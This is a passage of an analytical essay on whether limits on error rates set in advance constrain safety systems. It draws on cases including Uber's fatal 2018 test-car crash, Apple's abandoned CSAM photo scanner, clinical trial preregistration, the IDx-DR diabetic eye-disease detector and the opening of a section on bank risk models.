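The evidence for a second adjustment is weaker. Streetsblog (2018) relays a report in The Information, a technology publication, in which two anonymous sources at Uber said the company had tuned the system to be less sensitive to unidentified objects. Streetsblog also quotes a journalist who explained that cautious software makes the ride uncomfortable. Comfort may have influenced the original design, but Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, four months before the crash.

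It isn't clear who made these decisions, which the NTSB attributes to the Advanced Technologies Group as a whole. The group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, doubled as safety manager, so there was no dedicated safety manager to challenge action suppression.

### The backups that Uber removed

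The Volvo came with a factory system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver of a collision and then brake by itself. Uber had it switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving, which Volvo made possible, for reasons other than false alarms. Both companies said that their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the car's brakes had no way to decide between conflicting commands.

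Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also traveling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo said the pedestrian feature worked. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, restaged the crash on a closed course with a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. The NTSB concluded that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

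Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one in the autumn of 2017. Until then, one person watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver. It called this an operational decision that let it put more test cars on the road. Other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

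In an emergency that exceeded the braking limits, the car now depended almost entirely on one operator. The operator in Tempe spent 34% of her driving time looking down toward her phone. If emergencies came at random moments, about a third of them would have begun while she was looking away. One trip by one person is weak evidence about the rest of the fleet, but Uber could have measured how often its operators looked away, because every car had a camera facing the operator. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, yet between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

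The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. The investigators also cited research showing that the less often an automated system fails, the worse people are at monitoring it. By suppressing false alarms, Uber may therefore have made its operators less watchful while relying on them more.

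### What Uber changed afterward

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and reversed most of these choices before resuming in December 2018. It shortened the suppression period in steps and then removed it. The software could now brake hard even when that would only make a crash less severe, not prevent it. It also kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for jaywalkers. Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

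Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its software from September 2018. The new version recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her.

Uber also reported that false alarms had not increased since it abolished action suppression. That suggests the pause had done less to prevent false alarms than Uber assumed, but the evidence is limited because Uber was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, compared with up to 45 mph in Tempe. The reversal on the Volvo system is more informative, because within nine months of the crash Uber had solved the problem that had justified switching the system off. It moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority.

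### Guam had a written rule

Before Korean Air flight 801 crashed at Guam in 1997, FAA staff had restricted the low-altitude radar warning there to stop nuisance alerts. The case shows that a written rule can fail. The plane's separate ground-proximity system did sound in the cockpit before the crash.

The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) recounts that the FAA already had written guidance on such restrictions when the Guam settings took effect. In 1989, an airliner approaching Kansas City descended too early and struck transmission cables. No alert sounded because the plane was inside an area where the FAA had turned the warning off to reduce false alerts. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible, and by October 1993 the FAA had issued guidance to do so. Sixteen months later, the new settings at Guam turned the warning off almost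 everywhere.

FAA evaluators recorded the restriction in July 1995, but only as an "informational" item that required no follow-up, because the agency had no established policy on how the system should operate. A second evaluation, four months before the crash, did not mention it. The guidance, as the NTSB describes it, called for small areas but set no maximum size, so the evaluators had no limit against which to judge the one at Guam. With a maximum, they might have recorded the restriction as a finding that required action.

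### Would a limit on misses have stopped Uber?

Suppose Uber had written down, before it began testing in Tempe, that the car could fail to avoid at most 5% of staged pedestrians. The effect of that limit would have depended heavily on the scenarios Uber staged. The software might well have passed a test in which everyone used a crosswalk. A test with jaywalkers at night, some of them pushing bicycles, would probably have exposed the reclassification problem. Uber could have run such a test, since it already trained its operators on a closed course with motorized dummies.

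Uber would also have had to decide what counted as a miss. Under its design, a withheld brake was not a software failure, because the operator was supposed to step in. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* calls the operator the "primary countermeasure" in such situations. If the limit had covered only the software's misses, Uber could have classified the hardest cases as the operator's responsibility. Uber would have found it much harder to avoid a limit that covered the car and the operator together, especially if it had to repeat the test whenever it removed a backup.

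Such a limit would have affected the three changes differently. It would have been most likely to keep the Volvo system in use, because a fix existed and Uber only had to take the time to make it. Even a requirement to do at least as well as the system being replaced would have raised the issue, since the NTSB found that Uber's software was in some respects worse than Volvo's at avoiding collisions. It is less clear that the limit would have kept the second operator. Uber would have had to show that one person missed few enough hazards, and its own camera recordings might have shown the opposite. The limit would have been least likely to rule out action suppression, because false braking was a real danger, but Uber would have had to compensate for the suppression, for instance by alerting the operator as soon as the pause began.

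This assumes that Uber would have obeyed its own limit, but its record on other written rules suggests otherwise. Its policy required drug tests before hiring, at random and after a crash, but the operator in Tempe had never taken one, and nobody asked her to take one after the crash. A failed braking test would presumably have gone to the head of operations, who was responsible both for safety and for keeping the test program running. Nobody outside the company would have seen the result, because Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with an operator in the car. At Uber in March 2018, a written limit would most likely have recorded the weakening of these controls without preventing it.

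An outside requirement can also make matters worse if it covers the wrong error. California requires companies to report how often their test cars' software hands control to the human driver or the driver takes over. The NTSB notes the criticism that a company can lower this number by raising the threshold at which the software hands over control, which lets the car operate closer to danger. A company that has to report only these handovers and takeovers has a reason to reduce them, much as Uber did with false alarms.

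Pennsylvania chose a rule about the human backup instead. Its guidance of July 2018, which officials said the Tempe crash had significantly influenced, asks companies testing above 25 mph to put a second person in the front seat or give a single operator enhanced training. All six companies that tested in the state applied for a permit, though they did not have to, and by late 2019 all of them were using two people. The guidance may not be the only reason, since the crash had made everyone more cautious. An official could check for a second person by looking through the windshield, whereas a limit on misses would have required the state to trust or repeat the company's tests.

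## Apple's photo scanning: a published error rate that did not save the system

Apple published a very strict limit on one kind of error before its photo scanner had checked any customer's library. Nothing suggests that Uber ever wrote down how many hazards its test car was allowed to miss.

On August 5, 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) promised that the system would wrongly flag less than one account in a trillion per year. At that rate, a scanner covering 1.5 billion accounts would flag an innocent one about every 670 years. Apple abandoned the system sixteen months after announcing it, without ever switching it on.

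### How the scanner would have worked

The scanner looked only for copies of images that child-safety organizations already had on file. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) would give Apple hashes, which are numbers computed from the images, instead of the images themselves. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes. Apple's NeuralHash is a *perceptual* hash, which uses a neural network and should give the same 96-bit number when somebody crops, resizes or recolors a picture, but different numbers for different pictures.

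Before uploading each photo, the phone would compute the photo's hash and compare it with an encrypted copy of the list. The encryption would hide the result from the phone. The phone would then put the result and a low-resolution copy of the photo in a "safety voucher" and send it to Apple. Each matching voucher would carry one piece of a key, and Apple would need about 30 pieces from the same account to open any of that account's matching vouchers. Below that threshold, decoy vouchers would also prevent Apple from counting the matches.

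Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would check the low-resolution copies with a second, secret hash. If that hash also matched, human reviewers would look at the copies. If the reviewers confirmed that these were abuse images, they would disable the account and report its owner to NCMEC, which works with the police.

### Where one in a trillion came from

Apple (2021) explained the figure in a security review published the same month. It had compared 100 million innocent photos with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. Another 500,000 images, all adult pornography, produced none. To be safe, Apple assumed one false match per million images, about 33 times the rate it had measured.

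Under that assumption, a library of a million innocent photos produces one false match on average. If false matches are independent and *m* of them are expected, the chance of exactly *k* is

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

With *m* = 1 and *k* = 30, this is about 1.4 × 10⁻³³, far below one in a trillion (10⁻¹²). Apple set the threshold so high because it wanted a single number that would work even for a library larger than any customer had. By the same formula, a threshold of 30 meets Apple's one-in-a-trillion promise for libraries of up to nearly six million photos, and a threshold of five would have been enough for a library of 10,000. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, a post on a security blog, calls Apple's procedure fairly reasonable for accidental errors.

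Apple committed to a false-positive tolerance of one in a trillion. It could change the threshold of 30 matches as it learned more, as long as the new threshold still met that tolerance. It also promised to publish the threshold for every version of its operating system and to build it into software that outside researchers could inspect, which made its promise about false positives easier to check than most companies' promises.

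### What the figure depended on

The calculation holds only if one false match doesn't make another more likely. That is doubtful for photos, because people photograph the same things repeatedly. If one person's pictures share features that cause false matches in NeuralHash, that person could get many false matches while most people get none, and an average over 100 million photos would not show this. Open Privacy, a privacy research group, pointed out that Apple had said almost nothing about its test photos and that NeuralHash might not treat all kinds of image alike.

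Later tests suggest that it doesn't. In *neuralhash collisions* (2021), Roboflow, which makes computer-vision tools, compared 1.43 million photos from ImageNet, a standard research collection, with one another. It found two pairs of different images with the same hash (a nail with a ski, and a hatchet with a worm), a rate of about one in 500 billion pairs. Roboflow thought this was plausibly in line with Apple's figure. But in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran a similar comparison on 202,599 celebrity portraits and found 12 false pairs, or about one in 1.7 billion, roughly 300 times Roboflow's rate. The same number of photos without people produced no false pairs. Apple told the two researchers that it had reproduced all their results.

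At the rate for portraits, an innocent portrait would have about a one in a million chance of matching a list of just 1,700 similar portraits. But celebrity portraits are unusually alike, and Apple's own test, which used the real list, found far fewer matches. The threshold of 30 matches also allows for a lot of error. If each of somebody's photos had a one in 10,000 chance of falsely matching, a hundred times what Apple assumed, a library of 100,000 such photos would still have only about a one in four million chance of reaching 30 matches. That risk is 250,000 times higher than Apple promised, but still small.

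False matches are no longer independent if somebody chooses the photos on purpose. On August 18, 2021, a programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a version of NeuralHash reconstructed from code already on Apple's devices. Within hours, according to Vice, somebody else had made two clearly different images with the same hash. An attacker could use this method to make 30 harmless-looking pictures that match the list and send them to a victim. If the victim saved them to iCloud, the account would cross the threshold. Raising the threshold to 60 would not prevent the attack, because the attacker could make 60 pictures instead.

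The attacker would need to know some hashes on the list, which Apple encrypted, but anyone who has a known abuse image can compute its hash. Apple replied that the published code was a generic version of NeuralHash and that a second, secret hash would catch such fakes. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at Berkeley, told Vice that an attacker could only "annoy Apple's response team with some garbage images". Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* concludes "Not much", because analysts had already assumed such attacks were possible and because human reviewers would probably stop most false reports to the police.

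That seems right, but it means Apple's one-in-a-trillion figure covered only accidental errors. Users depended on the second hash and the reviewers for protection against deliberate attacks, and Apple had published no error rate for either.

### No figure for misses

Apple never stated a miss rate. The closest it came was publishing a computer scientist's assessment, *Apple's CSAM detection technology* (Forsyth, 2021), which calls the miss rate "moderate" without giving a number. Forsyth adds that the system was nearly certain to catch anyone who tried to store many known images.

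Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's tests give some idea of what "moderate" might mean. NeuralHash failed to match about 65% of the portraits that should have shared a hash with a near-identical one. When the researchers blurred the pictures in various ways, it failed to match between 47% and 77%. These rates may overstate the problem, because some of the pairs were separate shots in almost the same pose, not copies, and because the researchers counted only exact matches, though they read Apple's documents as accepting near-matches too.

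Even a 65% miss rate per image is compatible with Forsyth's claim about large collections. If misses are independent, somebody with 200 known images would almost certainly reach Apple's threshold of 30 matches, and somebody with 100 would do so more than 80% of the time. With 50 images, the chance drops below one in a thousand. Apple set the threshold at 30 to protect innocent users, but this meant that somebody with 20 known images would never be found, however accurate the hash. Anyone who knew about the scanner could also avoid it by turning off iCloud Photos.

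### What the critics objected to

An open letter from security experts and Apple customers drew more than 3,700 signatures in under 24 hours, according to iMore's *Thousands sign open letter to Apple demanding halt to CSAM scanning*. The letter, which appears in Zeus News' *An Open Letter Against Apple's Privacy-Invasive Content Scanning Technology*, mentions false positives only briefly and is mostly about what governments might later make Apple search for. It quotes the researcher Nadim Kobeissi, who noted that Apple already sold iPhones without FaceTime in Saudi Arabia because of local rules on encrypted calls, and asked what would happen if Saudi law required scanning for homosexuality.

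On August 19, more than 90 civil-rights groups made the same argument in a letter published by the ACLU (2021). They predicted that Apple would face pressure to search for pictures of protests and human rights abuses, and even for unflattering pictures of politicians.

Publishing an error rate can't resolve this objection, because errors are measured against whatever list the scanner uses. If a government got protest photos onto the list, the scanner could report every person who had them and none of those reports would count as errors.

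The ACLU letter criticizes unreliable algorithms only in connection with a separate feature, announced the same day, that warned children about sexually explicit pictures in the Messages app. Apple had published no error rate for that feature, so publishing one for photo scanning may have helped keep accuracy out of the dispute over the scanner. Yet the Messages feature launched in December 2021 and later expanded, while the scanner never launched. Messages showed its warnings on the child's phone and reported nobody to Apple or the police, so a false alarm did little damage and a government had less to gain from taking the feature over.

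To answer the objection about scope, Apple said it would refuse any request to add other kinds of images. It would use only hashes supplied by at least two organizations under different governments, and it would let auditors confirm this. Educated Guesswork replied that two governments could agree to submit each other's images, and that an audit of the list would show where a hash came from but not what the picture was. Apple's reviewers would see the pictures, but a government that could force Apple to change the list might also be able to force it to instruct its reviewers. In October, fourteen security researchers argued more broadly in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) that scanning on people's own devices creates serious risks by its nature, whoever runs it.

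Anyone able to inspect the software could check the threshold Apple had promised, but Apple's promise to refuse government demands depended on its willingness and legal ability to keep refusing.

### Withdrawal

Apple offered to appoint an independent auditor, but the outcry continued, and on September 3, 2021, Fortune (2021) reported that the company was taking more time to "collect input and make improvements". Inquirer's *After criticism, Apple says it will delay child safety updates* reported that some of Apple's own employees had also criticized the plan. Apple abandoned the scanner in December 2022. MacRumors' *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos* (2022) quotes Apple's statement that children can be protected "without companies combing through personal data". On the same day, Apple announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud Photos, which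 prevents even Apple from seeing the pictures of customers who use it.

Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, gave a fuller explanation in an August 2023 letter, which Pitz reprints in *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan*. Neuenschwander wrote that scanning would give data thieves new ways to get in and could lead to bulk surveillance. He asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political activity or religious persecution. Apple had tried to answer that question in its security review two years earlier.

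Neuenschwander discussed errors last in the letter. He mentioned innocent people on other platforms who had got into trouble for sharing ordinary pictures of their babies, but not Apple's published error rate of one in a trillion. Those cases are also a weak comparison for Apple's design, which searched for known images and would have matched a parent's new photo only by accident.

### The child-safety groups' reply

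Neuenschwander was answering Sarah Gardner, founder of the child-safety group Heat Initiative. She had complained about the withdrawal and announced a campaign against Apple's continued delay in detecting abuse images on iCloud. Thevergetoday.pages.dev (2022) reported that NCMEC, which would have been Apple's partner, was also unhappy with the decision.

Their case is serious because the abuse images exist now, whereas the misuse that critics feared was a prediction. Scanning for known images was also not new. More than 150 organizations already used PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash, typically on photos in their own data centers, where they can see everything. Forsyth considered Apple's design better for privacy than any other he knew. Developers did adapt PhotoDNA to find extremist videos, so the critics were right that such tools spread to new targets, but finding extremist videos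 is very different from hunting dissidents.

Apple had also given these groups little evidence to support their case. It published a figure for the harm the scanner might do to innocent users, but no estimate of how many offenders the scanner would find or miss, so nobody could say how much detection Apple was giving up when it dropped the scanner. An estimate wouldn't have settled the question of scope, but it would have made the lost detection harder to ignore.

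In December 2024, a woman whose childhood abuse images still circulate sued Apple in federal court in California on behalf of other victims, arguing that the company had announced a way to detect such images and then failed to use it. West Virginia's attorney general sued over abuse material on iCloud in February 2026. If plaintiffs can use a published safety design against a company that later drops it, other companies may decide it is safer not to publish one.

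## Trial registration: what happens to promises made before the data

Apple chose to publish its error rate, but in many countries, including the United States, the law requires medical researchers to enter what they plan to measure in a public register before they start a clinical trial. Many trials now have both a dated plan and a published result, so anyone can compare the two and count how often researchers followed their plans. Psychologists and economists have also begun registering studies, though the law mostly doesn't require them to.

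### What a registration fixes

A drug trial can go wrong in the same two ways as a monitor. It can show a benefit that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Researchers limit the first error with the *significance level*, the chance of declaring an effect when there is none, usually set at 5%. They limit the second with *power*, the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Power of 80% means a miss rate of 20%, and researchers increase power mainly by recruiting more patients. A registration that names the outcome, the analysis, the significance level and the number of patients therefore commits the researchers to both error rates.

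The 5% false positive rate holds only if a team tests one outcome. Suppose the team measures 12 independent outcomes of a drug that does nothing. The chance that at least one crosses the significance threshold is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If one does, and the team presents it as the outcome it had planned to study, readers will assume a false positive rate of 5% when the true rate was about nine times that.

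Researchers have an incentive to report positive results. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, cite evidence that journals are more likely to publish such results and that other researchers cite them more often. They describe two practices that follow from this. *P-hacking* means letting the data guide decisions about the analysis, often until the result is significant. *HARKing* (hypothesizing after the results are known) means inventing a theory afterward and presenting it as a prediction. Neither takes much dishonesty, because people who have seen the data can usually find a respectable argument for the choice that suits them.

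### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered in advance, and all of the 25 published later had. Of the older trials, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the newer ones.

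Twelve of the 25 newer trials did find a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that if these teams had been free to pick their main outcome afterward, the newer trials might have looked about as successful as the older ones.

The comparison has a serious weakness because the registered trials are exactly the later ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the drop just as well. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, leaving less room for new treatments to help. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin rule out a few alternatives, such as tougher comparisons (about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods), but they say they cannot show that registration caused the decline.

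Researchers can't easily redefine death, so total deaths offer a partial check on outcome switching. Five of the 24 older trials that reported total deaths found a significant reduction, compared with at most one of the 25 newer trials. If that decline is real, something besides outcome switching contributed to it, but the numbers are too small to tell whether it is real.

By contrast, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered and unregistered trials of new cancer drugs were equally likely to favor the drug, even after allowing for sample size, blinding and industry sponsorship. Registration probably did reduce false positives in heart research, but it can't plausibly explain the whole fall from 57% to 8%.

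### Who compares the plan with the paper

A register does nothing by itself if researchers can promise one outcome and report another without being challenged. To measure how often researchers switch outcomes, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the plan made before the trial began.

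They judged the papers by CONSORT, a reporting guideline that listed all five journals as endorsers. CONSORT lets researchers change an outcome after the trial has started, as long as the paper declares and explains the change.

Goldacre and colleagues found undeclared discrepancies between planned and reported outcomes in 58 of the 67 trials. Thirteen trials left out a main outcome altogether. The trials had planned about 12 secondary outcomes each, and the papers reported just over half of them. The average paper also added more than five new outcomes without saying they were new.

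The team then sent the journals a short factual letter about each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials | Main outcomes reported as planned | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

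*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print its letters. By then many doctors would have read the original paper and moved on.

The *New England Journal*'s editors replied that any interested reader could compare the paper with the plan, which took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. They also denied that the journal had ever required authors to follow CONSORT. Both they and *JAMA*'s editors cited a lack of space, although papers in both journals had included unplanned outcomes. *JAMA*'s editors regarded inaccurate register entries as a problem for the people who run the registers. The editors of *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", because a plan made at the start can turn out to be wrong.

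*Annals* was right about plans, but CONSORT already allows for bad ones. The editors were defending silent changes with an argument for open ones.

Goldacre and colleagues counted every undeclared change, including trivial ones, and deliberately didn't judge whether any could harm patients, so the 58 trials don't amount to 58 misleading papers. The *Annals* editors looked into the complaints and found nothing that would alter the conclusions. The *New England Journal* rejected every letter, but its papers reported almost all their main outcomes as planned. Its trials were also the most likely to have a public protocol (a full account of the plan), which may have helped.

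Psychology did no better at first. The journal *Psychological Science* awards a badge to papers whose authors registered a plan. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined papers that earned the badge in its first three years and found 27 studies with plans clear enough to compare with the published work. Two followed their plan, and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 each had at least one change that the authors didn't fully disclose. Thirteen had undisclosed changes to the statistical analysis and 12 to the rules for excluding participants. Either kind of change can turn a failed prediction into a successful one.

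Nobody had reviewed these plans before the journal awarded the badge. Some of the departures were harmless. One team, for example, planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake and said so. The researchers were also among the first in the field to try registration, and later ones may have improved. But a badge that goes to anyone who files a plan gives readers little reason to think the researchers followed it.

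### Vague plans and detailed ones

The American Economic Association's trial register requires only a bare outline, and researchers decide whether to attach a detailed analysis plan. Because the plan is optional, *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) could separate the effect of registering from the effect of planning. It covers 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals. For 83 of the articles, the trial was registered before it ended, and 44 of those also had a detailed plan.

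Their main test uses the *z-statistic*, an estimated effect divided by its standard error. A result with a z-statistic above 1.96 counts as significant at the 5% level. The 1.96 cutoff is a convention, so roughly as many results should fall just below it as just above. A surplus just above suggests that researchers pushed results past the cutoff or that journals rejected results below it.

Registration alone made almost no difference. Among results close to the significance threshold, the share that were significant was two percentage points lower in registered trials than in unregistered ones, a difference well within the range of chance. Among registered trials, however, that share was about ten points lower in trials with a detailed plan than in those without one. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that journals were 2.1 times as likely to publish a significant result as an insignificant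 one when a registered trial had no plan, and 1.4 times as likely when it had one.

One explanation is that a vague registration rules out very little. An author who registers "health outcomes" instead of "incidence of cardiac arrest" can report almost anything. About a third of the results in registered articles were for unregistered outcomes.

The evidence for detailed plans is weaker than it first appears. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and the difference disappears at the looser 10% significance level. They also scored how specific each registration was and found no clear advantage for the more specific ones. The biggest problem is that trials with a detailed plan looked no better on the main test than unregistered trials. Perhaps researchers who register without a plan are an unusual group, with something to gain from looking rigorous.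 Brodeur and colleagues also warn that plans might lose their value if journals made them compulsory, because researchers who now write them willingly would be joined by others who write as little as possible.

In psychology, van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 registered studies with 193 unregistered ones on similar topics. They expected fewer positive results in the registered group but didn't find them. The registered studies did more often include a power calculation, and they typically had larger samples, which lower the miss rate. So registration may have reduced misses, which the researchers had no reason to hide, but done little about the false positives it was meant to prevent. The two groups may also have differed from the start, since careful researchers are probably more likely to register.

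### Review before the results

In a *Registered Report*, the journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results, so researchers have much less reason to manipulate them. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

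Some of that gap must reflect which studies are done as Registered Reports. A researcher who doubts a famous finding has good reason to test it in this format, where a negative result is guaranteed publication. Still, it is hard to believe that honest predictions came true 96% of the time. The format also does not seem to produce dull research, which some psychologists had feared. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports against 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They judged the Registered Reports more rigorous and no less novel.

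Parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic powers, is a good test of registration because, if such powers don't exist, every supported hypothesis is a false positive. In that case, about 5% of honest tests should be significant at the usual level. One of the field's journals tried an early form of Registered Reports from 1976 to 1992. According to *Registered reports*, a study of that experiment, 8.4% of the tests in those papers were significant, compared with 28.4% in the journal's other papers.

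The newest evidence comes from a register that the University of Edinburgh's Koestler Parapsychology Unit has run since 2012. Its administrators review every plan for a study meant to confirm a hypothesis, and almost every submission has needed revision. Once testing begins, nobody can alter or withdraw the plan. In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) report that the registered studies found support for 16 of their 100 hypotheses. Unregistered studies from the same journals and years reported support for 95 of 204, or 47%. If psychic powers don't exist, the register appears to have removed roughly three quarters of the excess over the 5% expected by chance.

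Wiseman and Watt argue that scrutiny made the difference, since the registered studies that van den Akker and colleagues examined had not gone through such a review, and about 68% of results were positive in both registered and unregistered studies. Their explanation seems plausible to me, but it rests on a comparison between two very different fields.

Watt also helped to found the register. Only 38 of its 53 confirmatory studies had posted results, so some failures may still be unreported.

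### The eye-disease detector

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and fewer than half of American patients get the recommended eye exams. IDx-DR, a system made by IDx, analyzes retinal photographs taken in an ordinary doctor's office and determines, without a specialist, whether the patient needs to see one. Before testing the system, IDx set limits on both missed cases and unnecessary referrals, with advice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which would decide whether the company could sell it.

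*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) states the limits as *sensitivity*, the share of patients with more than mild disease that the system flags, and *specificity*, the share of patients with mild or no disease that it clears. A sensitivity of 85% is a miss rate of 15%, and a specificity of 82.5% is a false positive rate of 17.5%.

| | Floor | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
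|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites in 2017, and the researchers could fully analyze the results of 819. IDx-DR missed 25 of the 198 patients with the disease and wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 without it. The percentages in the table differ slightly from those calculated directly from these counts because they come from a statistical model that IDx had also specified in advance.

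The floor and the goal do different jobs. The trial had to rule out a sensitivity below the floor, p₀, and needed enough patients to do so reliably if the true sensitivity equaled the goal, p₁. The standard formula for the number of sick patients is

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.04 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 2.5% chance of passing a system that is only as good as the floor, and the 1.04 to a 15% chance of failing one that meets the goal. With a floor of 75% and a goal of 85%, the formula gives 149 patients, which is the number in the plan. So IDx had set error tolerances for the trial as well as for the detector.

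The trial also shows how much a limit can depend on its wording. Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its 85% endpoint, and its measured sensitivity did. But the confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial didn't establish that the true sensitivity is above 85%. A system with a true sensitivity of 84% would score at least 85% in about a third of trials this size. The whole interval is well above 75%, so the trial did establish that the true sensitivity exceeds that level.

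IDx paid for the trial but couldn't tune the system to it. An outside contractor locked the software before the first patient arrived, held the images and results, and kept IDx away from them until the data were final. A second contractor managed the data. Experts at an independent reading center graded better photographs of the same eyes without seeing IDx-DR's results.

Forty patients had no usable expert grade. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7%, below the goal but still above the floor.

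The choice of test cases mattered as much as it does for AI monitors. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than in real clinics, where staff were newly trained and the reference standard was stricter. A limit based on what IDx-DR was meant to replace would have been far looser, because in earlier studies eye specialists examining patients directly had found 33% to 73% of cases by the same standard.

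The FDA authorized IDx-DR in April 2018, the first time it had allowed an AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. The FDA's summary, reproduced on the website Innolitics, limits the authorization to one camera model, which helps keep new images similar to those in the trial. It also describes a protocol for deciding when an algorithm change is large enough to need a new submission. For a 2022 update, IDx compared the new version with the old one on the original trial's data, and both error rates were slightly lower, according to another document on Innolitics. By 2026 the manufacturer was reporting use in more than 1,000 clinics, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

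IDx's promise had advantages that most of the registered trials lacked. It consisted of numbers, so nobody could satisfy it by measuring something else. People outside the company compared the results with the plan as part of the trial, so readers didn't have to spend seven hours doing it themselves. The FDA could also keep the product off the market. Medical journals can likewise reject a paper, but the five that Goldacre and colleagues studied seem to have seldom used that power to make authors declare changes to their plans.

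IDx-DR passed, however, so its trial can't show what the FDA does when a system fails. The application for a competing system, AEYE-DS, gives a hint. AEYE-DS can work from two photographs or four. Its maker, AEYE Health, set a minimum specificity of 87% and required the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed it, a stricter test than IDx had faced. According to the company's summary, also on Innolitics, the two-photograph version passed. The four-photograph version, evaluated as a secondary test in the same trial, had a measured specificity of 88.6% but failed because the lower end of its interval was 85.2%. The FDA cleared both versions in November 2022.

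AEYE Health argued that the shortfall would only send some extra patients to a specialist and that the four-photograph version missed fewer patients with the disease. That version caught 54 of 57 cases and the other caught 53, a difference of one patient. But the FDA's legal question was whether AEYE-DS was substantially equivalent to IDx-DR, which had needed only to rule out a specificity below 77.5%. AEYE Health faced no consequences for missing its own limit, which was much tighter than the one the FDA had already accepted for IDx-DR.

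## Bank risk limits: JPMorgan, Silicon Valley Bank and the Basel backtest

IDx could not adjust the measurements that decided whether its eye-disease detector passed, but a bank that limits its own risk usually builds the model that measures that risk. If the bank exceeds a limit, it can sell holdings, raise the limit or change the model. JPMorgan Chase in 2012 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2022 both changed their models.

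International banking rules include a test of such models, the Basel backtest. It counts how often a bank loses more than its model allowed for, and the bank must hold more capital if that happens too often.

### From the board's statement to a trader's limit

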